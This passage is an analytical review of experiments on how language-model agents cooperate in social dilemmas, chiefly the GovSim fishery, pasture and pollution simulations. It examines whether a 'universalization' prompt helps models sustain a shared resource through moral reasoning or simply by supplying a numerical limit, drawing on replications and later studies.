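These results do not show that more reasoning always reduces cooperation. In the public goods study, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, although the highest setting had only one run and also produced more free-riders. Cooperation can also fall sharply without any written reasoning. In one of the social dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B, with its reasoning switched off, cooperated 99% of the time when shown one earlier round and 25% when shown eighty. Gemma 3 12B almost always cooperated at every history length.

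In the broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in ten cooperation games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time in its standard form and 39.3% with extended thinking. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for V3. The standard models also wrote some text before choosing, so these results compare less reasoning with more. Li and Shirado found the largest drops in cooperation in models that otherwise answered immediately, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

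Cooperation was more closely associated with which company made the model than with reasoning. The four larger Claude models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 6% and 2% of the time. The larger Claude models also cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperated, whereas the small DeepSeek model learned to defect in the same situation. However, Affonso ran each of these pairings only once.

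Behaviour in the last round helps show why a model cooperates, because the partner has no chance to respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, which fits a model that cooperates to benefit in later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in round 9 and 57% in round 10, which suggests that it either treats cooperation as a goal in itself or doesn't take into account that the partner can't respond after the last round.

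In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against programs and estimate before each new round how likely the partner was to cooperate. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with "generous" programs, which rewarded cooperation and were lenient about defection, and in 18% with "extortionate" ones, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. Three older models without built-in reasoning had cooperated in 74% of rounds with the generous programs. The researchers note that the two generations also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

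The same models played a control game in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer reasoning models always cooperated. At least in this comparison, the reasoning models followed the payoffs more closely, which leads to cooperation in this game but can lead to defection in another.

In the last round, similar forecasts led to opposite moves. When playing generous partners with a good reputation and friendly expressions, GPT-5.2 put the likelihood that their partner would cooperate at 0.88, and Claude put it at 0.98. GPT-5.2 then defected in all ten games, while Claude cooperated in all ten. Whether the forecast led to cooperation or exploitation depended on how each model chose its own move in response.

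## The universalization sentence in the GovSim commons simulation

Unlike SCoT, universalization does not require an agent to predict what its partner will do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on language models in GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation).

### From Kant's question to fishing hooks

The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that people should act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. People ask an everyday version of this, "What if everybody did that?", about skipping an election or picking flowers in a public park. One missing vote almost never changes a result, so the actual consequences of not voting can't explain why many people think it's wrong.

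Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people reason this way. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same can give the wrong answer. For example, society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but nobody thinks becoming a dentist is wrong. The researchers therefore took the question to be what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the same. Most people don't want to be dentists, so society would not collapse if everyone felt free to become one.

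In their main story, twenty people are fishing in a lake on holiday, and a new hook lets each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others aren't interested in it, and in the other they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John's using the hook does no harm in either version, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable when the others weren't interested and only 44% did when the others were.

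A second experiment kept the others' interest high and varied the danger. When too many hooks would destroy the fish population, 51% found John's action acceptable, compared with 93% when any number of hooks was safe.

The difference from prediction is easy to write down. Let *U*(*n*) be how well things go for the whole group when *n* people use the hook, *w* the number who would like to use it, and *a* the number who actually will. Someone who judges by the forecast compares *U*(*a*) with *U*(*a* + 1), the outcome if John joins in. Someone who universalizes compares *U*(0) with *U*(*w*). Levine and colleagues put the chance that such a person accepts the action at

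1 / (1 + exp(*τ*(*U*(0) − *U*(*w*)) + *β*)),

where *τ* sets how much the outcome matters and *β* is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting. For John, *a* is zero in both versions of the first story, so the forecast cannot explain why people judged them differently.

The researchers estimate from the differences between conditions that about a third of their participants universalized. In a later experiment, they varied the number of interested people. 55% of participants always accepted John's action, 18% always rejected it, and the other 27% changed their answer, mostly when the number became large enough to cause harm.

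### Opposite advice about the same lake

Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, five people fish it, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to a maximum of 100 tons. The lake refills completely if the group takes no more than 50 tons a month. A person who universalizes looks for the largest catch that all five could take within that limit, which is 10 tons each, while a person who forecasts starts with 50 tons and subtracts what they expect the other four to take.

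| Forecast for each of the other four | Their total | Largest safe catch, given the forecast | Largest safe catch if everyone takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tons | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 tons | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 tons | 48 | 2 | 10 |
| 25 tons | 100 | None | 10 |

With cautious neighbours, the forecast allows a catch of 30 tons, three times what universalization allows. With slightly greedy ones, it allows only 2 tons, and a fifth person who followed universalization and took 10 would let the stock shrink to 84 tons. In the last row, the others will empty the lake whatever the fifth person does. A selfish forecaster would take as much as possible before the fish ran out, while a universalizer would still take 10, which protects the lake only if enough of the others universalize too.

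### The rules of GovSim

GovSim uses the same lake. Its five agents, John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, all run on one model. Each month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents want more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish one unit at a time to randomly chosen agents who still want more.
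3. A "mayor" announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently, and the simulation stops after twelve months regardless. The agents are told to make as much money as possible over the long run, and each ton earns $1,000. The basic rules in the prompt don't specify a final month, so the agents have no known endpoint from which to apply backward induction.

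Piatti and colleagues wrote three scenarios with the same arithmetic. In the fishery, the agents catch fish. In the pasture, they are shepherds who decide how many flocks to graze, and each flock eats one hectare of grass. In the pollution scenario, they own factories on a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water.

The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take this month without leaving less for next month. If *h*(*t*) is the stock in month *t* and *g* is the growth factor, here 2, the threshold is

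*f*(*t*) = max{*x* : *g*(*h*(*t*) − *x*) ≥ *h*(*t*)}.

This comes to half the stock, which is 50 tons when the lake is full, or 10 for each of the five agents. A group that takes exactly this much keeps the stock where it is, even when the stock is low. If the lake holds 60 tons and the agents take 6 each, it will hold 60 tons again next month. If they stopped fishing for a month, the lake would refill, and afterwards they could take 10 each.

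Three simple cases show how little room there is for error:

| Each agent takes | Left after month 1 | Start of month 2 | What follows | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 50 | 100 | The same every month | 120 tons in 12 months |
| 15 tons | 25 | 50 | The agents ask for 75 tons and empty the lake | About 25 tons in 2 months |
| 20 tons | 0 | 0 | No fish remain | 20 tons in 1 month |

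A single greedy agent does less damage and can profit from overfishing. If four agents take 10 tons and one takes 20, the lake starts the next month at 80 tons. It refills if everyone then takes 6 tons. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons and the others catch 16 each, whereas every agent would have caught 20 if all had taken 10 tons a month.

John's hook harmed nobody, but in GovSim, once the other agents are fishing at the limit, every extra ton taken from a full lake leaves two tons less next month. An agent that only worked out the consequences of its own catch would already have a reason to stop at 10 tons. Good results in GovSim therefore don't show that a model has universalized.

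The main measures are:

- **Survival time:** the number of months, at most 12, before the resource collapses.
- **Survival rate:** the share of runs that last all twelve months.
- **Total gain:** the average amount each agent collects, at most 120 units if the group never exceeds the threshold.
- **Efficiency:** the group's total as a share of the 600 units it could have taken sustainably. This is the total gain divided by 120, so the two measures carry the same information.
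- **Equality:** one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1, or 100%, when all agents collect the same amount.
- **Over-use:** the share of individual harvests that exceed an agent's share of the threshold.

### Most models emptied the lake at once

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, with the temperature at zero. The table averages the fifteen runs.

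| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eleven other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

Most of the models in the last row took everything in the first month, before their first conversation, so they never had a chance to negotiate.

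GPT-4o's 53% means eight runs out of fifteen: all five in the fishery, two in the pollution story and one in the pasture. The researchers suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, while the other stories require a model to keep track of two things, such as sheep and grass. GPT-4o's agents were too cautious in the fishery. Each caught 71 tons over the year, about 6 a month, when it could safely have caught 120.

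These results are now out of date. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for twelve months in every run without the added sentence. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that a model with only 14 billion parameters could play sustainably. Five agents in an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a different reasoning prompt, each chose 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it.

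### The sentence and its number

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the failing models weren't working out how taking too much would affect the group, so they added a sentence stating the consequence to each agent's memory. The fishery version reads, "Given the current situation, if everyone fishes more than *F* tons ..."

When an agent chooses its catch, the prompt gives it the rules, the place and date, its memories and then the question, with an instruction to think step by step. The base agents, which are prompted without the universalization sentence, get the same instruction, so the chance to write out reasoning can't by itself explain a better result with the sentence. It could explain a better result for SCoT when SCoT is compared with one-token answers.

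Piatti and colleagues set *F* equal to the threshold *f*(*t*), which by their formula is a total for the whole group, 50 tons when the lake is full. A sentence that used 50 would be true but would give very poor guidance, since five agents taking 20 tons each would already empty the lake.

The number is almost certainly each agent's share. The printed prompt for the pollution story has 10 in that position, not 50. In the fishery, when the prompt included the sentence, GPT-4-turbo's agents each caught exactly 120 tons, the total from taking 10 a month. The over-use measure also compares one agent's harvest with *f*(*t*), which makes sense only if *f*(*t*) is a share. *Kant-Q* (2026), which rebuilds the fishery to test a learning algorithm, likewise defines the threshold as half the stock divided by the number of agents, rounded down. That algorithm universalizes by design because it learns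 a single action for all the agents. Each of them catches the full 120 tons.

Besides stating the consequence, the sentence gives the agent an exact limit. It leaves the agent to decide whether taking more would be wrong.

### What the sentence changed

The researchers tested the sentence in all three scenarios. They left out Claude 3 Opus because of its cost. They report results for 14 models, and the one they label GPT-4 has the same baseline scores as GPT-4-turbo, so plain GPT-4 seems to be missing as well.

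On average, the sentence added 4 months of survival, 29 units of total gain and 24 percentage points of efficiency (*p* < 0.001 for all three). These averages exclude the two cases that already had the maximum survival time, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the fishery. The next table gives the average survival time in months for eight of the models, without and with the sentence.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
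|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.6 | 1.0 → 2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

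The gain in survival time averaged 4 months but varied widely across models and scenarios. With the sentence, 12 of the 42 combinations of model and scenario survived the whole year in every run, compared with 2 without it. Survival time didn't change in 8 of the 40 combinations that had room to improve. The average gain across the 14 models was 5.1 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution story.

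The differences between scenarios are hard to explain by how well a model understands the moral idea. Llama 3 70B's survival time rose from one month to twelve in the fishery and pollution scenarios but did not improve in the pasture, where the arithmetic is identical. The pasture sentence is clumsier, with an extra phrase about "consuming 10 hectares of grass" that the model may have misread. Five runs of each combination are too few to conclude much more.

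In the fishery, GPT-4o survived every run with or without the sentence, but its total gain rose from 71 to 117 tons when the sentence was added. Although the sentence warns against taking too much, GPT-4o had been fishing well below the limit. With the limit stated in its prompt, it fished close to it, so the warning worked as a target, at least for this model.

### Agents that cannot talk

The agents can also settle on a limit through conversation. To measure its effect, Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B. These tests did not use the universalization sentence.

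Without talk, over-use was 22 percentage points higher (*p* < 0.001). Survival time was about a month shorter, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.109), and the change in total gain was not significant either. In the fishery, all four models survived at least as long without talking. Survival time fell most clearly in the other scenarios, from 10.2 months to 2.3 for Claude 3 Opus in the pasture and from 9.2 to 2.4 for GPT-4o in the pollution scenario.

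Some of the difference in over-use may come from how the researchers counted it. In a run that ends in the first month, five agents make five harvests, so the rate should be a multiple of 20%. Yet Claude 3 Haiku's published rate for such runs with talk is 35.71%, or 5 out of 14, in every scenario. If the count included something other than harvests when the agents talked, the rates with talk are too low. Such an error would produce the pattern seen in the pasture, where GPT-4-turbo survived for less time with talk than without (2.0 months versus 2.8) but had a lower over-use rate (35% versus 74%).

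A counting error can't explain all the results. In the fishery, GPT-4o's over-use rose from under 1% to 32% when its agents could not talk, although every run lasted twelve months. The agents often took more than their share, but never enough to destroy the stock.

When the agents did talk, GPT-4-turbo classified more than half of their messages as attempts to negotiate. In most conversations, they settled on limits at or below the threshold. Agents running on GPT-4-turbo tended to propose limits lower than necessary.

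### A greedy newcomer

An agreed limit may not hold when a newcomer arrives who never agreed to it. To test this, the researchers had four GPT-4o agents share the fish stock for three months and then added a fifth. Its prompt described an agent that wanted to make money, would break rules to do so and didn't care whether any fish remained in the future.

| Average over the three scenarios | Five ordinary agents | With the newcomer |
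|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53% | 33% |
| Survival time | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Total gain | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality | 94% | 72% |

Every fishery run with a newcomer still lasted twelve months, but no group with a newcomer survived the year in the pasture or pollution scenario. In one fishery example, the newcomer took a large catch in month 4 and then cut back after the others talked to it.

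The newcomer may not be the only cause of the collapses. Groups in the pollution story lasted 3.4 months on average, so some must have collapsed before the newcomer's first harvest in month 4. The researchers also changed the original agents' prompts to say that the agents cared about their village and its people. Piatti and colleagues don't report a run with a friendly newcomer, which would have separated the effect of greed from that of a late arrival.

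Universalization offers no obvious defence against a newcomer that takes more than an equal share of the fish. If the other four agents followed it, they would keep taking their equal share and the stock would keep shrinking. To protect the lake, they would have to predict the newcomer's catch and reduce their own, or persuade the newcomer to stop overfishing.

### The belief test

Piatti and colleagues also looked for skills that set the successful models apart. They asked each model four kinds of questions about GovSim, 150 of each, and compared its accuracy with its survival time in the simulation without the universalization sentence. In the table, *R*² is the share of the variation in survival time between models that a linear fit on accuracy explains.

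| Test | What the model has to work out | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | How much will be left next month if each agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | How much to take this month | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with an assumption | The most each agent can take without shrinking the stock, if all take the same | 0.76 |
| Threshold, with beliefs | The most each agent can take without shrinking the stock | 0.82 |

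The last test requires the same calculation as the one above it, without the assumption of equal catches. The researchers describe it as forming a belief about the other agents, and they conclude that models which do this well survive longer. But the question gives no information about what the others want or have done, and the only correct answer is the equal share, which a model can find by dividing half the stock by five. A model that made a real forecast, for example that one neighbour would take 30 tons, would get the question wrong.

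Even a better test of beliefs would not show that reasoning about others causes cooperation, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Accuracy on all four tests rises with survival time, and the correlation is strongest for the question about how much to take, which is almost the same task as playing one month of the simulation. To find out whether beliefs matter, researchers would have to change only what an agent expects of the others, perhaps by giving some agents a true forecast of the others' catches and some a false one.

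Several models also do not fit the pattern. Llama 3 70B answered 76% of the belief questions correctly in the fishery, 65% in the pasture and 97% in the pollution story, yet its agents used up the resource in the first month of all fifteen runs. Claude 3 Opus answered 99% correctly in the pollution story, but its agents used up the resource in the first month of every run there.

Llama 3 70B could usually calculate the limit when asked, but it seems not to have used the limit when choosing a harvest. GPT-4 had the same trouble with the alternator in the Battle of the Sexes. With the limit in its memory, Llama 3 70B survived the full year in two of the three scenarios. Claude 3 Haiku, by contrast, got only 3% of the belief questions right in the fishery but survived every run there with the sentence, probably because the sentence gave it a number it could not work out itself.

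## Whether the moral idea or the number produces the gain

The universalization sentence in GovSim states the safe catch for each agent, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. An agent could therefore do very well by copying the number every month and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

Taken literally, the sentence gives a selfish agent little reason to stay within the limit. It describes what happens if everyone exceeds the limit, so an agent that expects the others to comply could decide to exceed it alone. The moral part of universalization is refusing to make oneself the exception, and an agent that treats 10 as the right answer doesn't have to consider this.

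Three groups of researchers have repeated the GovSim experiment, and two of them also varied how explicitly the prompt stated a limit.

### Repeating the fishery experiment

Curvo and colleagues ran each model in the fishery three times without the sentence and three times with it. The table gives the average survival time in months and the average catch per agent in tons.

| Model | Survival time without the sentence | Survival time with the sentence | Total gain with the sentence |
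|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 120.0 |

Without the sentence, the models from the original study succeeded and failed as they had before. With it, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 lasted 12 months, up from 8 in the original study. However, some of the published gains without the sentence can't be right, because a full lake gives five agents at most 20 tons each in one month, and several models that lasted only one month have averages between 26 and 33 tons.

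GPT-4o-mini seems to have copied the number. Without the sentence, its agents each took 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake. With the sentence, every agent caught 120 tons over the year without ever taking more than its share, so all 180 monthly choices across the three runs must have been exactly 10 tons.

Other models stayed further below the limit. Llama 3 8B's agents never exceeded it, so the lake stayed full and the number in the sentence stayed at 10. Yet they caught only 5.5 tons a month on average, and GPT-3.5's agents averaged 7.4. These models seem to have treated the number as a maximum and chosen their own catches below it. Most of the Llama 2 models' agents exceeded the limit in the first month, even though they had the same number in memory.

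The study also tested two small Qwen2.5 models, but its text and tables contradict each other. In the tables, the sentence raised the survival time of the model with 7 billion parameters from 1.0 month to 7.7 and barely helped the one with half a billion. In the text, only the smaller model improved. The published running times fit the text better, since longer simulations usually take more computing time. With the sentence, the smaller model's average run rose from about 8 minutes to 26, while the larger model's fell from 67 to 57. Someone may have swapped the two models, so neither result is reliable evidence.

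### A warning that made GPT-4o catch more

With the sentence, GPT-4o's total gain rose from 71 tons to 116, or from about 6 tons a month to nearly 10, almost exactly as in the original study.

This is hard to explain as a response to a moral warning. The lake would refill completely if everyone caught 6 tons, so an agent catching that amount would have no reason to change after considering whether it would do harm if everyone did the same. But the sentence also implies that 10 tons is safe, so the most likely explanation is that this information corrected a mistake about the lake.

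Universalization can also favor a larger catch, if an agent asks which catch it would most want everyone to take. The answer is 10 tons, because smaller catches waste fish. On this view, GPT-4o universalized better when it raised its catch. But it needed to know the limit to do so, and it had not acted on that limit until the sentence stated it.

The results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo don't distinguish between the explanations, because their agents already caught 119 and 120 tons without the sentence, which left almost no room for improvement.

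### Prompts with and without a number

A better test would vary the moral idea and the number separately. The table lists the four possible prompts, with invented examples for the two that the original experiment left out.

| | Without a number | With a number |
|---|---|---|
| **No appeal to what everyone does** | The base prompt | "The lake can sustain a catch of 10 tons for each person." |
| **Appeal to what everyone does** | "Consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as you." | The universalization sentence |

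Piatti and colleagues compared the top left with the bottom right, so they changed both parts at once.

Silverio and colleagues examined this distinction using small open models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They confirmed that the sentence improves results, but concluded that the improvement comes mainly from the numerical instructions rather than the principle. They then tried a wider range of prompts based on social reasoning, and those with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

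This is the most direct evidence that the number produces the gain. But an abstract prompt can fail either because the idea of everyone acting alike doesn't affect the model's choice, or because the model applies the idea and gets the arithmetic wrong. Small models are especially likely to make arithmetic errors. A prompt that contains the answer removes the need for arithmetic, so the comparison tests a model's arithmetic as well as its response to moral ideas.

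In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) tested universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction. They also tested a prompt based on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will have in it. In GovSim the five agents have the same role, so the veil gives an agent a reason to divide the fish equally but no information about how many fish the group can take.

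Older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones handled implied limits better. Models trained to reason also outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Both findings make sense if the number replaces a calculation, because a model that can work out the limit gains little from reading it.

### What universalization could still contribute

The argument that the number produces the gain is weaker if finding the number is part of universalizing. An agent that considers only its own catch can't work out a safe amount, because that depends on what the other four take. Supposing that all five take the same amount leaves only one unknown. The moral question starts from the same supposition, so working through it also sets up the arithmetic.

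*Kant-Q* illustrates this with algorithms that learn by trial and error. In one method, each agent learned its own action but shared a reward based on the group's total catch. The lake lasted twelve months and the agents caught 113 tons on average, but some caught far more than others, and 16% of the catches exceeded an equal share of the limit. The main method learns one action for all five agents, and this requirement to act alike was enough to find the equal, sustainable catch. These algorithms are not language models, so the result doesn't show that a language model prompted with the same idea would find that catch.

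In the main story of their experiments on people, about John's hook, Levine and colleagues also stated how many hooks would destroy the fish, and the moral reasoning was still necessary. But they gave those facts to both groups, whereas in GovSim only the agents with the universalization sentence received the limit.

The sentence may also help a model use a limit that it could have calculated, as it seems to have done for Llama 3 70B. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest for one month on their own, even the best picked the sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. These models failed partly because nothing prompted them to connect the limit with their own choice. A plain statement of the limit might prompt that connection as well as an appeal to what everyone does.

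Piatti and colleagues describe the intended effect without mentioning a number. A naive agent decides to take as many fish as it can, then imagines all five agents doing the same and realizes that the lake would collapse. Most of the original models emptied the lake in the first month, and this thought could stop an agent from doing that. It is less useful for choosing between 10 tons and 15, though that choice also decides whether the lake survives.

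To separate these effects, researchers could state the limit in the basic rules for every agent and add the appeal for only half the groups. *Theory of Scene* instead leaves the sentence out of its version of GovSim, because it treats the sentence as outside help with the reasoning that a coordination method should produce.

### The same arithmetic with trash

Wording can change the results even when the prompt contains no limit. Curvo and colleagues kept the same mathematical structure but replaced the lake with a shared house where trash builds up, and they left out the universalization sentence. Each month the agents decide how much trash to take out, which takes time and effort. The house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units.

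Eight of the eleven models lasted twelve months in every run, compared with only three in the fishery without the sentence. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 2 13B went from one month to twelve, and Llama 2 7B from one month to an average of eleven. The smallest Qwen model did worse than in the fishery, failing before it completed a month.

The researchers suggest loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than about making an equal gain. A simpler explanation is that the agents habitually name large numbers, which empties the lake but cleans the house. GPT-4o-mini's agents each took 20 tons of fish in the first month, and taking out 20 units of trash each would have helped. Their success in the house may not mean they understood the shared problem any better.

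The agents did discuss the problem differently, however. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V3's agents had agreed to take out at least 15 units each but had taken out between 7 and 14. They lowered the minimum to 12 and proposed that one of them take out 5 extra units each month, in rotation. Rotas like this did not come up in the fishery. The researchers think the models may have learned the idea from text about household chores, where taking turns is common.

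The same study tested a Japanese translation of the fishery prompts, again without the sentence. The researchers thought the emphasis on group harmony in Japanese culture might make the agents more cooperative, but concluded that the translation made no significant difference. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months, GPT-4o lasted eleven and GPT-4o-mini lasted one.

The catches changed more than the survival times. DeepSeek-V3's total gain fell from 119 tons in English to 86 in Japanese, while GPT-4o's rose from 71 to 87 despite the shorter run. The researchers published no measure of variation for the Japanese runs, so these differences could be partly chance. Still, they show that agents can survive for twelve months in both languages while catching very different amounts.

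### Friendly and hostile agents

The strongest evidence that social wording matters comes from Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave GovSim agents prompts describing the agents' feelings about one another. A typical prompt defined attitude on a scale from −1 (hostility) to 1 (affection), gave a score for every pair of agents, and told the agent to consider these attitudes in all its decisions. Other versions described how much the agents trusted one another's statements or followed one another's proposals.

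None of this changed the rules of the lake or gave any information about a safe catch. The researchers ran each condition five times and combined the usual GovSim measures into one score, weighted mostly toward survival and avoiding over-use. The table shows how many more points groups of three agents scored when all relations were positive than when all were negative.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
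|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.4 | 39.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7 | 50.2 | −21.1 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero. The exceptions were Qwen3 32B's results for attitude and influence.

A few lines about how the agents regarded one another made a difference of 82 points to GPT-4.1's score, which is about as large as the difference could be. If three agents split the whole lake equally in the first month and all their catches count as over-use, they score about 17 points out of 100. The difference is therefore roughly the gap between immediate collapse and nearly perfect play.

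Agents did not always score higher when the prompt described positive relations than when it left relations out. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, which suggests that the large difference between its scores with positive and hostile relations came mostly from hostility lowering them. Llama 3.3 70B's gain depended on which pairs the prompt described. With positive influence, it gained 41 points when the relations linked the five agents in a chain and 0.3 points when they formed a tree.

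These results make it hard to argue that only numbers matter in GovSim, because GPT-4.1 could manage the lake and a hostile description was enough to stop it. The results don't show that an appeal to universal behaviour would help about as much as the hostile description hurt.

They also show a weakness in comparing prompts with and without an extra sentence. Shen and colleagues told some groups of three that all their relations were neutral, and in 11 of 12 cases these groups scored lower than groups told nothing. A statement that seems to add nothing can change how a model plays. A test of universalization should therefore include a control sentence, such as one about the weather on the lake, as well as the usual base prompt.

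### Whether newer models need the sentence

A model's size no longer reliably predicts whether it needs help, since a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 14 billion parameters can sustain the shared resource. Later studies of shared resources have more mixed results, partly because they change the rules.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120, and whatever remained after each round doubled, up to the original $120. When all the agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B lasted all twelve rounds in every run, while o4-mini averaged 8.8 rounds.

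Restraint was much easier in this game than in GovSim. The agents earned about 33 cents for each dollar they took out, plus an equal share of whatever remained. Taking one more dollar reduced an agent's share by 25 cents, so the agent gained only about 8 cents in the current round and left a smaller pool for the next one. In GovSim, an agent keeps the full value of every extra ton. GPT-4o-mini's success here is therefore consistent with its failure in the fishery.

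Rehm (2026) used a setup closer to the original fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. Five agents shared a lake of 100 tons with the usual growth, but each needed 7 tons a round to stay in the game and could save surplus fish. The next table gives the results, averaged over five runs, for the version in which the lake was healthy and the agents could not make laws. Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of the most it could have taken sustainably.

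| Model | Rounds before collapse (at most 12) | Agents left after round 12 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 21.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 10.0 | 4.0 | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 11.8 | 3.8 | 86.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 12.0 | 4.6 | 87.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.0 | 5.0 | 70.0% |

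Most of these models did far better than those in the original study, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the lake's fish stock collapsed within about three rounds. Its agents did not usually take all the fish at once, as many of the older models had. They caught about 26 tons each before the collapse, close to what each agent gets when everyone takes 15 tons in the first month.

Mistral Large 3 made the opposite mistake. The lake lasted in every run and the group never took more than the limit, but on average more than three of the five agents dropped out because they hadn't caught enough fish. Like GPT-4o in the original fishery, these agents could have taken more without harming the lake, so information about the limit might have helped them.

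GPT-5.4 Mini's efficiency was exactly 70% in every run, and its agents shared the fish equally. Each agent caught 84 tons over twelve rounds, or 7 tons a round, which was the minimum it needed to stay in the game. The sustainable catch was 10 tons. The agents appear to have caught only the minimum that the rules emphasized and left the other 3 tons in the lake. This is a hint that even a 2026 model may settle on a given number when a short calculation would produce a better one.

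When Rehm let the agents propose laws and vote on them, Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted 10.4 rounds instead of 2.6. Catch limits were the most common kind of proposal across all the models. Haiku's agents may have been able to work out a reasonable limit once they had to write one down, which fits the idea that some models benefit more from a reason to do the calculation than from being given the answer. But the program also enforced the laws, which could explain the improvement.

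These results understate what current models can do, because the main experiments left extended reasoning off and used mostly small or mid-sized models. But *MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) still reports collapses in a simulation where three agents decide how many cows to keep on shared grassland. Its preliminary runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the timing of the collapses depended on how much history the agents remembered and whether they could communicate.

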